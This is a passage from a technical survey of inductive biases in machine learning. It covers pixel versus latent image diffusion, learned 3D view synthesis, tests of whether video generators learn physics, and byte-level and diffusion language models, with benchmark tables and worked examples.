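| RAE | Latents | 1.25 billion | 146 | 1.13 |
| JiT-B | Pixels, plain | 131 million | 25 | 3.66 |
| JiT-H | Pixels, plain | 953 million | 182 | 1.86 |
| JiT-G | Pixels, plain | 2 billion | 383 | 1.82 |

JiT's advantage over ADM is weak evidence about convolution, because training methods improved greatly between the two. SiD2 is a closer comparison. At this resolution, the SiD2 version that needs less compute scores better than JiT-H and uses less compute per pass. At 512 × 512, JiT-H scores better than SiD2 (1.94 against 2.19) but uses about a third more compute, while SiD2 uses the same amount as before. These figures therefore don't show clearly whether a built-in hierarchy helps, and they don't control for the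 amount of training.

The compute JiT needs hardly changes with resolution, because Li and He enlarge the patches along with the picture. DiT's compute rises from 119 to 525 billion operations when the picture's width doubles. But making JiT larger eventually stopped helping much. JiT-G has twice as many parameters as JiT-H, yet its FID is only 0.04 lower at 256 × 256. Li and He attribute the small gain to overfitting, and they had to stop training JiT-G early.

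### Pixels against latents in 2026

Several newer pixel models improve on JiT, some of them by adding structure. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the transformer a U shape, narrowing each element's list of features in the middle of the network and widening it again, and reaches an FID of 1.61. *Scale as a Modality* (2026) runs a separate transformer for each of several levels of detail and passes information between them in both directions. By contrast, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) improves JiT-B's FID from 3.66 to 2.96 with the same number of parameters.

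The evidence still favours latent models. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compared pixel and latent models in large-scale training on captioned pictures. With matched compute, the latent model learned image structure and the match between picture and text faster, and it stayed ahead throughout. This is better evidence than the published ImageNet scores because both models were trained under the same conditions. *DiffusionBench* (2026) likewise found that JiT and two other pixel models were much worse than latent models at producing pictures from text. It also found no strong correlation between ImageNet FID and text-to-image quality among latent models, so small differences in FID deserve little weight.

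The compute figures above leave out the training of the pretrained networks that latent models rely on. Developers train the autoencoders with a pretrained image classifier, and RAE also uses DINOv2, a network that learned visual features from unlabelled pictures. JiT uses neither, so part of the latent models' lead may come from this additional training on images.

The autoencoder's decoder, which turns latents back into pixels, already appears unnecessary. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) replaced it with a single linear layer on the diffusion transformer. FID improved from 1.12 to 1.06 for one latent model and from 1.38 to 1.36 for another. For the second model, the change saved 622 billion operations per picture, 2.6 times as many as one pass through the transformer requires. Both models still generate in a latent space, so what the encoder keeps still affects the result.

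### What designers still choose by hand

The designer assumes that images should be compressed, but the encoder learns how to compress them during training. In *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026), encoders improved as a power law in training compute over about two orders of magnitude. Such an encoder is closer to the general methods Sutton recommends than to a hand-designed description of images.

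People still choose the patch size by hand in both latent and pixel transformers. If each pixel of a 256 × 256 image were a separate element, attention would have to compare about 4.3 billion pairs, while JiT's 256 patches give 65,536. Patches also bring back some of the structure of convolution. JiT's first layer groups neighboring pixels into patches and multiplies every patch by the same matrix, which makes it a convolution with a 16 × 16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time.

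Without position codes, a transformer would have no information about how the patches are arranged. JiT adds a position vector to each patch and uses rotary codes, a technique from language models that makes the attention between two patches depend on their relative positions. Adding rotary codes and normalising the queries and keys together improved JiT-B's FID from 7.48 to 6.69. The codes identify which patches are neighbours, but the network has to learn from the images how much neighbours matter.

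## Three-dimensional scenes and video

The position codes in an image transformer describe a flat grid of patches. A photographed scene also has depth, so a chair covers different pixels when the camera moves. In view synthesis, a program receives a few photographs of a scene and must produce the view from a new camera position. Designers have long built the geometry of this task into their programs. Most video generators have no built-in laws of motion, and researchers have tested how much physics these models learn from training videos.

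### The geometry that designers build in

A camera pose is the position and orientation of a camera. Projection determines where each point of the scene appears in the picture. If a point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it, it appears at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

in pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 256. A lamp 1 metre to the right and 4 metres ahead appears 64 pixels right of centre, and so does a tree 2 metres to the right and 8 metres ahead. When the camera moves half a metre to the right, the lamp shifts to 32 pixels and the tree to 48. The nearer object moves farther across the picture, so a program that has the poses can calculate depth.

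An explicit scene representation records what occupies each part of space. A radiance field is a function that gives a colour and a density for every point. Gaussian splats are a large collection of soft, partly transparent blobs. To colour a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and blends the colours along it:

C = Σ c_i α_i (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) … (1 − α_{i−1})

Here c_i is the colour and α_i the opacity of the i-th blob on the ray. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.75, it supplies three quarters of the pixel's colour and leaves a quarter for everything behind it.

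Known poses guarantee control, because the same pose means the same viewpoint in every scene. Projection guarantees correct perspective for any point whose position is known. An explicit scene guarantees that all the pictures agree, however many the program draws. *LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the generator Zero-1-to-3, which has no explicit scene, produces each view separately, so its views can contradict one another. Later generators produce several views together but guarantee consistency only within that set. However, an explicit scene can be consistent and still wrong, for example with a wall in the wrong place.

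### Sitzmann's forecast and the reply from Brown

Vincent Sitzmann, an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2026 essay, *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision*, that these representations will disappear, along with camera poses. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes his prediction that computer vision "as we know it is about to go away". Researchers still train models for separate tasks such as tracking points or reconstructing scenes. Sitzmann thinks world models, which predict how a scene will change, skip these intermediate steps and solve a far more general problem. He expects whatever remains of computer vision to become part of systems trained end to end, from camera images to actions.

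The vision group at Brown University replied in February 2026. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* first disputes the premise that vision exists only to guide action. Engineers use computer vision to measure objects, and artists use it to make scenes for virtual reality headsets. These uses need three-dimensional output, but they don't show that a model needs three-dimensional structure inside it, so they answer only part of Sitzmann's argument.

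The reply also objects to calling 3D a hand-crafted representation. Objects have shapes and positions whether or not anyone models them, and doctors treat a CT scan as raw data even though a computer reconstructs it from X-rays. But the group distinguishes the physical quantity from its digital encoding. Gaussian splats are one of several encodings, and a designer can accept that space has three dimensions without building splats into a network. The argument therefore supports collecting 3D data more than it supports any particular architecture.

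Researchers also dispute how much data each approach needs. A Brown University group notes that image generators train on billions of pictures and video generators on millions of hours of footage, while TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, used fewer than a million examples. The reconstruction models DUSt3R and VGGT used 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points. The group concludes that models may learn more per example from 3D data, but says this needs further measurement. The comparison is weak because generating single objects is a much narrower task than generating any video, and because DUSt3R and VGGT also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images.

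Built-in geometry may reduce the number of examples a model needs, which helps when 3D datasets are small, but it can also limit how many examples the model can use. A model that needs a camera pose for every training picture can't use most of the video on the internet. *RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the poses usually come from slow programs such as COLMAP, which estimates camera positions by matching details across photographs and is sometimes wrong.

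*3D & The Bitter Lesson* proposes, as a compromise, including 3D tasks in the pre-training of a general model. This would still make use of 3D data without requiring a 3D representation in the network.

### View synthesis without an explicit scene

The Large View Synthesis Model (LVSM) of Jin and colleagues is a test of whether view synthesis needs an explicit scene. It is a transformer that takes photographs with known camera poses and directly outputs a picture from a new viewpoint, without projection formulas, splats or a rendering equation. It cuts each photograph into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and attaches a description of the ray through every pixel. For the new view, it receives only the rays and predicts the colours.

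A ray's Plücker coordinates consist of its direction d and the cross product o × d, where o is the camera's position, making six numbers in total. Moving the camera along the ray changes neither d nor o × d, since (o + sd) × d = o × d, so the six numbers identify a line in space. They are the main geometric information that LVSM still receives.

One version first compresses the photographs into 3,072 learned vectors that represent the scene. The direct version skips this step. Jin and colleagues trained both versions on images of 730,000 synthetic objects from the Objaverse collection and, separately, on about 80,000 video clips of indoor and outdoor scenes from RealEstate10K. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared pixel error, so an increase of 3 decibels means about half the error. ABO and GSO are collections of everyday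 objects.

| Model | Explicit scene | ABO | GSO | RealEstate10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplane-LRM | Radiance field | 27.50 | 26.54 | – |
| MVSplat | Gaussian splats | – | – | 26.39 |
| GS-LRM | Gaussian splats | 29.09 | 30.52 | 28.10 |
| LVSM, compressed | None | 29.81 | 29.32 | 28.58 |
| LVSM, direct | None | 32.10 | 32.36 | 29.67 |

The direct version beat GS-LRM on all three datasets, although GS-LRM is a larger transformer with the same number of layers. Its lead was widest on ABO. Jin and colleagues attribute this to materials that hand-crafted representations handle poorly.

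LVSM outperformed splat-based models even when trained with little compute. A version with half the layers, trained on two graphics processors for a week, scored 28.56 on RealEstate10K, above the 28.10 of GS-LRM, which trained on 64. An even smaller version trained on one processor scored 27.66, compared with 26.39 for MVSplat, the best earlier model trained on a single processor. If built-in scenes saved compute, they should have helped most in these small training runs. Splats only approximate how light behaves, so the accuracy they lose may outweigh the training they save. These tests did not vary the number of training scenes, so they do not show which approach is better when scenes are scarce.

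LVSM also has weaknesses that come from learning to render. After training on square pictures, its wide pictures were sharp in the middle and blurred at the sides. The blending formula for splats applies to rays at any angle, whereas LVSM's training included few rays spaced like those near the edges of a wide picture. The direct version must also process all the photographs again for each new view. LVSM is not strictly a generative model, because it returns one image per viewpoint instead of drawing samples. In regions that no photograph shows, it often produces flickering noise.

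### Learning the camera as well

RayZer removes the pose labels too. It divides the pictures of a scene into two sets, A and B, and works in three steps:

1. A transformer estimates the pose of every picture and one focal length for all of them, and a fixed formula converts these into rays.
2. Another transformer builds a learned scene from the pictures in set A and their rays.
3. A last transformer draws the pictures in set B from that scene and the rays estimated for them.

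The loss compares the drawn pictures with the real ones, so training needs only images. Jiang and colleagues compared RayZer with GS-LRM and the compressed LVSM, which received camera poses in both training and testing. The PSNR scores were:

| Dataset | Source of the poses | GS-LRM | LVSM | RayZer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL3DV | COLMAP | 23.49 | 23.69 | 24.36 |
| RealEstate | COLMAP | 24.25 | 27.00 | 27.48 |
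| Objaverse | Exact | – | 32.34 | 31.52 |

RayZer did better than its rivals when the camera poses were estimated, but worse when they were exact. Jiang and colleagues suspect that COLMAP's errors hold back the models that rely on it, and those models did fail on scenes that are difficult for COLMAP, such as those with glass or white walls. The results partly support both sides of the dispute. Accurate geometric measurements helped, as the Brown group would expect, but a model could do without estimated ones.

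RayZer still contains a good deal of structure. On DL3DV, where the full model scored 24.36, changing parts of it had these effects:

- Replacing the rays with plain pose numbers lowered the score to 22.73.
- Replacing the poses with unconstrained vectors lowered it to 23.13.
- Shuffling the video frames during training, which removed information about which pictures were neighbours, lowered it to 20.56.
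- Building the scene before estimating the poses lowered it to 13.31.
- Replacing the learned scene with Gaussian splats stopped training from converging.

So the explicit scene got in the way, while the rays and the order of the steps were valuable.

The scores have another weakness, because RayZer needs a pose to draw a test picture and estimates that pose from the test picture itself. *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable* (Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann, 2025) tested whether such poses describe camera movement by taking the poses from one video, using them to draw another scene, and measuring whether the camera followed the same path. RayZer failed. Its "poses" mostly described how to blend the neighbouring pictures, which is useless in a scene with different pictures. Mitchel and colleagues had to write their own version of RayZer, but RayZer's developers confirmed that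 this version was faithful.

Their own model, XFactor, represents a pose as 256 unconstrained numbers. It first trains on only two pictures at a time, so it can't produce a picture by blending two others. It also hides complementary parts of the pictures to make two pairs that share a camera movement but little visible content. XFactor must extract the movement from one pair and use it to draw the other.

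The two-picture XFactor scored 44.8 out of 100 for agreement between camera paths on DL3DV, and 39.4 without the exchange between pairs. When Mitchel and colleagues then required rigid poses and rays, as in RayZer, the score fell to 26.4. Giving XFactor an extra picture from the start reduced the score to 6.3. The number of pictures the model saw at once therefore made the largest difference, and requiring rigid poses and rays lowered the score more than removing the exchange did.

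This is good evidence for Sitzmann's claim that a network can learn what a camera pose is. It doesn't yet show that designers should discard known poses, because a score of 44.8 is far from exact control, which a model given correct poses has by design. XFactor's pictures also blur and warp when the new viewpoint is far from the old one. The people who designed the masks still built geometric knowledge into the training task, by using the fact that hiding part of a picture doesn't change the camera's movement.

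### Whether video generators learn physical laws

A video generator could learn the laws of motion or copy the motion in the most similar training video. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tried to distinguish these by training diffusion transformers on simulated balls that roll, fall and collide. The models received the first three frames of each video and generated the rest.

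For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest of the models compared across all tasks had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

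The mistakes resembled training cases. One model was trained only on fast balls, with mirrored copies added so that the balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Mirroring preserves the physics, but here it gave the model more cases to copy. Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square. Such changes of shape occurred in all 1,400 tests.

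The model did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from eight types, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the test videos physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, but 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. More varied training data could therefore replace some knowledge of physical laws, though not for speeds beyond the training range.

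These models had at most 456 million parameters and were trained from scratch on a narrow set of simulations. Newer models are pre-trained on large video collections, but *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the leading ones frequently break physical laws. A faulty video doesn't prove, however, that the network contains no information about those laws.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), Esmati, Nath and colleagues looked for that information by running three video generators backwards, from real videos to noise, and recording their internal activity. They then used a linear classifier on this activity to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. The classifier was right 81 per cent of the time on average with activity from the generator Wan, compared with 71 per cent for V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos in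 its own learned features. Accuracy was at chance with the compressed videos that the generators receive as input, so the distinction arises inside the transformer. This shows that the information is present, but not that the generator uses it to produce correct motion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested the motion in generated videos. They added a small number of weights to six pre-trained video generators and trained those weights on 5,206 videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement but no equation for the lamp, and the loss contained no physics. Before this training, none of the models could produce a normal swing.

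The most demanding test concerns how long a swing takes. For a pendulum released at an angle θ₀, in radians, the period is approximately

T ≈ T_n (1 + θ₀²/16)

where T_n is the period of very small swings. The full formula makes a swing from 60 degrees 7.1 per cent longer than one from 10 degrees. The terms responsible for this effect account for only 0.74 per cent of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could nearly ignore them and still have a low loss.

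| Behaviour | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|
| The swing is strongest when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency | 6 of 6 |
| The lamp stays on the arc that its rod allows | 5 of 6 |
| Wide swings take longer, given two seconds of earlier motion | 5 of 6 |
| Wide swings take longer, given a single frame | 1 of 6, in three of four runs |

The last two rows show that a model can learn a law but fail to apply it. Given one picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, the Hunyuan model left it hanging in the air. Given two seconds of video in which the lamp swung to that same position, the model continued the motion with nearly the right period. The difficulty was working out the lamp's state from one frame.

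When Li and colleagues halved, changed or stopped the shaking after six seconds, Wan followed the correct new motion in 60 of 63 cases, so the models were not simply replaying training videos. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that video generators can only imitate the nearest case. Pre-training may explain why they differ from the earlier results of Kang and colleagues, who deliberately left it out. But the newer models learned about one kind of system from thousands of examples, so the results do not show that they would apply the same mechanics to a system they had not trained on.

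Li and colleagues also tried a double pendulum and a block that rocks from edge to edge. The models learned continuous motion better than brief impacts. This is consistent with the Brown group's doubt that ordinary video can teach a robot the details of contact, though a rocking block is much simpler than a hand holding an object.

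## Text: the units a model reads and the order in which it writes

Text has no rotations or camera poses to build into a model, and little in a standard transformer is specific to language. But developers of most language models fix two things by hand. A tokenizer cuts text into units before the model reads it, and the model writes in those units from left to right. Some researchers now let the network learn the units, and others train it to write in many orders instead of one.

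### What byte-pair encoding saves and what it breaks

Computers store text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, and an English letter takes one byte. Byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the commonest neighbouring pair, shortens the 14 characters of banana_bandana like this:

1. The pair "an" occurs four times. Merging it gives b·an·an·a·_·b·an·d·an·a, which is 10 units.
2. "b·an" and "an·a" now occur twice each. Merging "b·an" gives ban·an·a·_·ban·d·an·a, which is 8 units.
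3. Merging "an·a" gives ban·ana·_·ban·d·ana, which is 6 units.

Developers run this procedure once on a large collection of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, and then apply the resulting merges to everything the model reads. GPT-2's tokenizer averages about 4.6 bytes per token on English text, so a passage of 8,192 bytes becomes about 1,800 tokens. The transformer's layers then process about 4.6 times fewer elements than if the model read bytes, and attention compares about 21 times fewer pairs.

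The model receives only an identifying number for each token. In the example, "banana" becomes one number for "ban" and another for "ana", and the model can't tell from these numbers alone that the word contains three a's. If a vocabulary contains 380 but not 381, then 380 is one token and 381 is several, so their digits don't line up for addition. Merges follow frequency, so a tokenizer cuts words from a language that is rare in its training text into many short pieces. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists arithmetic, spelling and the cost of using a model in different languages among the effects of tokenization that researchers study.

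Larger models partly overcome the spelling problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained token models and byte models on roughly the same text and tested them on CUTE, a set of exercises in manipulating words and letters. The token models' score rose from 69.9 per cent with 200 million parameters to 80.8 per cent with three billion. The byte models scored above 99 per cent at every size.

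### Cutting text where it becomes hard to predict

A plain transformer that reads bytes spends as much computation on easy letters as on hard ones. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the M of the answer is hard to predict, but the remaining letters of "Mozart" are easy. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, developed at Meta, uses this difference to divide text into patches:

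1. A small language model, trained beforehand, reads the bytes and gives a probability p(v) for each possible next byte v.
2. A program computes the entropy H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which measures how uncertain the small model is. With 16 equally likely bytes, H is 4 bits. If one byte has a probability of 0.97 and another has the rest, H is 0.19 bits.
3. The program starts a new patch wherever H exceeds a threshold.
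4. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector.
5. A large transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder uses its output to predict the next bytes one at a time.

Patches have no fixed vocabulary, so the designer can lengthen them by raising the threshold. The large transformer then runs less often, and the designer can use the saved computation for a bigger one. Lengthening tokens is less efficient. The tokenizer for Llama 3, Meta's language model, increased the average token length from Llama 2's 3.7 bytes to 4.4, but needed a table of token vectors four times as large.

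Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a Llama 3-style token model, each with eight billion parameters, using the same training compute. BLT averaged 61.1 per cent on seven tasks, and the token model averaged 60.0. A version of BLT that cut the text at spaces scored 58.0, but its patches were longer and it needed less computation to run. The comparison between BLT and the token model is not quite fair, because the researchers lowered BLT's threshold for the tests, which improved its scores but made its large transformer run more often.

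Longer patches made a clearer difference. When the models used the same amount of computation per byte after training, token models were better at small training budgets, but BLT models with patches of six or eight bytes overtook them at 2.5 to 3 times the amount of training data that is optimal for a token model's compute budget. Developers often train far beyond that optimum to get a good model that takes little computation to run.

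BLT also handled misspelt or otherwise distorted text better than the token model, averaging 64.3 per cent on a common-sense test, compared with 56.9. But Llama 3.1, a token model trained on 16 times as much data, also reached 64.3, so more data can make up for this disadvantage of tokens. Results for languages with little training data were uneven. BLT scored 12.7 for translating Bengali into English, compared with 4.7 for the first token model, but 7.7 for English into Thai, compared with 10.5.

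The small model that chooses BLT's boundaries does not learn from the large model's errors. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies entropy boundaries as a heuristic, alongside rules such as splitting text at spaces.

### Training the boundaries with the rest of the network

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns its boundaries from the same prediction errors as its other weights. An encoder made mostly of state-space layers, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory, turns each byte into a vector. The network then compares neighbouring vectors:

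p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

Here q_t and k_{t−1} are learned linear functions of the vectors at positions t and t − 1, and cos is the cosine of the angle between q_t and k_{t−1}. A chunk starts wherever p_t is at least one half. Only the vector at the start of each chunk enters the large main network, and a decoder turns that network's output into predictions for every byte.

Training such cuts is difficult because a cut either happens or doesn't. A slight change in the weights usually leaves all the cuts where they were, so gradient descent gets no signal about how to move them. H-Net solves this by blending the outputs of neighbouring chunks:

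z̄_t = P_t ẑ_t + (1 − P_t) z̄_{t−1}

where ẑ_t is the main network's output for chunk t and P_t is the probability of the boundary that starts it. If P_t is 1, the chunk keeps its own output. If P_t is 0.5, half of the result comes from earlier chunks. The prediction error now changes smoothly with P_t, so training can make useful boundaries more certain.

The network could still make every byte its own chunk, which saves no computation, or merge so many bytes that it loses information. A second loss term discourages both. If F is the share of positions with a boundary, G the average of p_t and N the intended chunk length, the term is

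N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

Its slope with respect to G is N(NF − 1)/(N − 1). When more than 1 in N positions have a boundary, the slope is positive, so training lowers the probabilities. When fewer do, training raises them. The main network can itself be another H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger ones.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Hwang and colleagues trained two groups of models on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text. Within each group, the models used nearly the same computation per byte as a token transformer, which had 760 million parameters in one group and 1.3 billion in the other. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks.

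| Model | Units | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token transformer | Byte-pair tokens | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Plain transformer | Single bytes | 44.1% | – |
| H-Net, fixed chunks | Every six bytes | 51.6% | – |
| H-Net, space rule | Cuts at spaces and similar bytes | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one stage | Learned | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two stages | Learned | 55.5% | 58.2% |

Learned boundaries alone gave no clear advantage on English, since the space rule did about as well as the one-stage H-Net and slightly better in the larger group. Adding a second stage consistently improved results. In the larger group, the two-stage H-Net started with a higher prediction error than the token transformer, but its error was lower after 30 billion bytes and the gap kept growing.

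Researchers compare the prediction error of models with different units in bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the number of bytes in the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the choice of units affects this score even for untrained models that give every unit the same probability. An untrained byte model scores 8 bits per byte, while an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens averaging 4.6 bytes each scores log₂ 50,000 / 4.6, or about 3.4. Among 85 trained models that differed only in their tokenizer and what followed from it, bits per byte correlated weakly with results on four tasks, and the strongest correlation was −0.30. The task scores in the table are therefore useful additional evidence for the two-stage H-Net.

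*Bolmo* (2025) disputes how the token model's computation is counted. It argues that a figure of 0.42 billion operations per byte, also the figure for the smaller token transformer here, treats looking up a token's vector as a large matrix multiplication. Assuming a vocabulary of 128,256, it says this overestimates the computation by up to 25 per cent. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which Hwang and colleagues list for this model, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent. Either error is too small to explain the result, because the smaller two-stage H-Net matched the average accuracy of the larger token transformer, which uses about 60 per cent more computation per byte.

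### Chinese, code and DNA

Learned boundaries should help most where spaces are a poor guide to the structure of the text. Chinese has no spaces between words, and each character takes three bytes. On a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage H-Net scored 66.3 per cent, the H-Net with the space rule 62.9 and the token transformer 59.9. On computer code, where spaces and punctuation mark much of the structure, the learned boundaries and the space rule were almost equal in bits per byte (0.3161 and 0.3163), and both beat the token transformer (0.3376).

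DNA has no obvious places to cut. On DNA, H-Nets reached the same prediction error as plain networks with about 3.6 times less data. But they also had about twice as many parameters, so chunking may not account for all of the reduction. In *dnaHNet*, Shah, Li and colleagues developed a successor that also learns to chunk raw DNA. They point out that ordinary tokenizers cut through meaningful units such as codons, the groups of three letters that each specify an amino acid.

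### Larger byte models in 2026

The first H-Nets matched token transformers of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and could take up to twice as long to train as ordinary networks. In October 2026, Cartesia, an AI company where two of H-Net's inventors work, reported results for an improved version in *From Tokens to Bytes I*. In controlled comparisons over a range of sizes, one-stage H-Nets needed up to three to five times less compute than token transformers. A larger two-stage H-Net outperformed an open model with three billion parameters while using a tenth of the data and compute. The controlled comparisons are better evidence for learned units, because the comparison with the open model could also reflect other differences in training.

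Developers can also convert a finished token model to bytes. *Bolmo* did this with models of one and seven billion parameters and found that the converted models matched or surpassed leading token models. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which such a conversion took less than 1 per cent of the usual training and largely preserved the original model's performance. These models inherit most of their knowledge from training on tokens, so their success does not show that training on bytes from the start is better.

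Another approach trains a byte model to imitate a token model's probabilities. According to henry (2026), in *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了*, researchers at Meta and the University of Washington used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the teacher. Extrapolating from their scaling laws, they predict that as compute grows, byte models will overtake token models trained in the same way, and that the byte models' accuracy will level off 4 percentage points higher. Sutton's argument would lead one to expect this crossover.

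### Whether the learned units are words

The one-stage H-Net puts most of its boundaries at spaces in English text. In the two-stage version, the first stage cuts at spaces and after the first few letters of a word, since the rest of the word is then easy to predict. The second stage forms words and short phrases such as "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a passage, the network still often cut between words, so it does not rely on the space character alone.

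A network can develop similar units without a chunking layer. Wang and colleagues had a byte model with one billion parameters copy strings of words written without spaces. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model read from the same position while writing several letters. They then averaged the bytes into groups of about four for 7 of the model's 28 layers, without retraining. The byte model performed almost as well as before, but the same change badly damaged a token model. The byte model's inputs included learned vectors for short strings of neighbouring bytes, which gave it some help with local patterns.

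This is a larger-scale counterpart to the networks that learned to group symbols in the random hierarchy model. But learning the units did not reduce computation the way tokens do. A plain transformer may learn that the end of "Mozart" is easy to predict, but it still runs all its layers for each letter. The byte models of Wang and colleagues predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same compute. Running the token models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, which suggests that much of the byte models' advantage came from doing more computation per parameter.

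H-Net saves this computation because its designers built in the assumption that text divides into consecutive chunks, each of which a single vector can represent. They also set the number of stages and the intended chunk length. Hwang and colleagues call the comparison of neighbouring vectors an added inductive bias, and they found that removing it made the results worse. H-Net is more general than a tokenizer because the same design can learn different units for English, Chinese and DNA, but it is less general than the plain byte transformer it outperforms. Cartesia describes H-Nets as truly aligned with the bitter lesson. That description fits if the lesson is taken to rule out fixing the units by hand, but not if it is taken to rule out building in a hierarchy.

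### Left to right, or in any order

The chain rule of probability works in any order, so a model could predict the last word of "dog bites man" first and the other two afterwards. Left-to-right models learn only one of the six possible orders for these three words, while masked diffusion models learn all six.

To train a masked diffusion model, a program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network reads the visible tokens on both sides and predicts the hidden ones. In the standard form, the loss is the sum of −log p over the hidden tokens, divided by t. To see what this measures, take one token in a text of L tokens and one set of k other tokens that are visible. Averaged over t, this case has a weight of

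∫₀¹ t^(L−k−1) (1 − t)^k dt = k!(L − k − 1)!/L!

This is also the probability that, in a random order, exactly those k tokens come before the chosen one. The masked diffusion loss is therefore the left-to-right loss averaged over all L! orders.

For "dog bites man", a left-to-right model learns three predictions, one for each word given those before it. A masked model learns twelve, because it may have to predict each of the three words from any subset of the other two. For ten words, the numbers are 10 and 5,120. But a masked model gets less training signal from each pass, because it learns only from the hidden tokens, on average half of them, while a left-to-right model learns from every token. Ré (2026) notes in *Next-Concept Modeling* that diffusion language models need many passes over a dataset to reach good quality. These models can write several tokens at once, but they process the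 whole text at every step, and their quality falls quickly when they take fewer steps.

### Many passes over limited text

Training on the same text many times becomes worthwhile when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared 100 masked diffusion models with 100 left-to-right models, varying their size, the amount of distinct text and the number of passes over it. When text was limited, the diffusion models reached a lower error and did better on tasks. The paper attributes their advantage to the variety of orders in which they learn to predict words.

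*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossover in closely matched training runs. Its largest test made about 150 passes over 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a left-to-right model trained in the same way. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the full run takes about 1.5 × 10²² operations, compared with 10²⁰ for a single pass. The crossover comes later with more or better text and earlier with larger models. A developer with enough new text for the whole training budget may therefore never reach the crossover.

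In both studies, the model with the weaker assumption about order did better when data were scarce. Welling's argument about bias and variance suggests the opposite, since strong assumptions should help most with little data. One explanation is that hiding different tokens on each pass works like data augmentation and turns one text into many training examples. Ni and colleagues list this as one of three causes, along with learning to predict tokens in any order and doing more computation per example.

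*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It trained a standard left-to-right model, a full diffusion model, and a third that kept the left-to-right loss but had some input tokens hidden, as in diffusion. The standard model began to overfit after about 10,000 training steps, and its task scores began to fall after about 30,000. The other two kept improving, with nearly identical error and task scores. These results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from hiding parts of the input, and that a model can gain it while still writing from left to right.

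That conclusion conflicts with Ni and colleagues' finding that adding noise to a left-to-right model's inputs or weights helps but cannot close the gap. The kind or amount of noise may explain the difference. If hiding tokens proves sufficient, the experiments are evidence for a better training method but provide little evidence about whether left-to-right order is a harmful assumption. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) similarly treats diffusion as one of many ways to withhold information from a model during training, and points out that nobody has shown it to be the best.

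Ré proposes generating text from coarse to fine. One network learns to compress a text into several levels of codes, and a transformer then generates the levels one at a time, producing all the codes within a level at once. On one text dataset, its samples scored better than those of the strongest diffusion model of similar size, and it generated them 21 times faster. It also beat left-to-right models on Sudoku puzzles. The network learns the codes from data, but the designer still decides that the coarse ones come first.

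## Long sequences: built-in memory against learned priors

Raw audio and text read as bytes form very long sequences. Attention needs a lot of memory and computation at these lengths because it keeps every past element and compares each new one with all of them. State-space layers, like those in H-Net, instead compress the past into a state of fixed size. This takes less memory and computation, but it builds in an assumption about which parts of the past will matter later.

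### Two kinds of memory

Suppose each element has 1,000 features. After 100,000 elements, an attention layer has stored 100,000 keys and 100,000 values, or 200 million numbers, and made about five billion comparisons. A state-space layer that keeps 64 numbers per feature stores 64,000 numbers however long the sequence is, and it does the same amount of work for each element.

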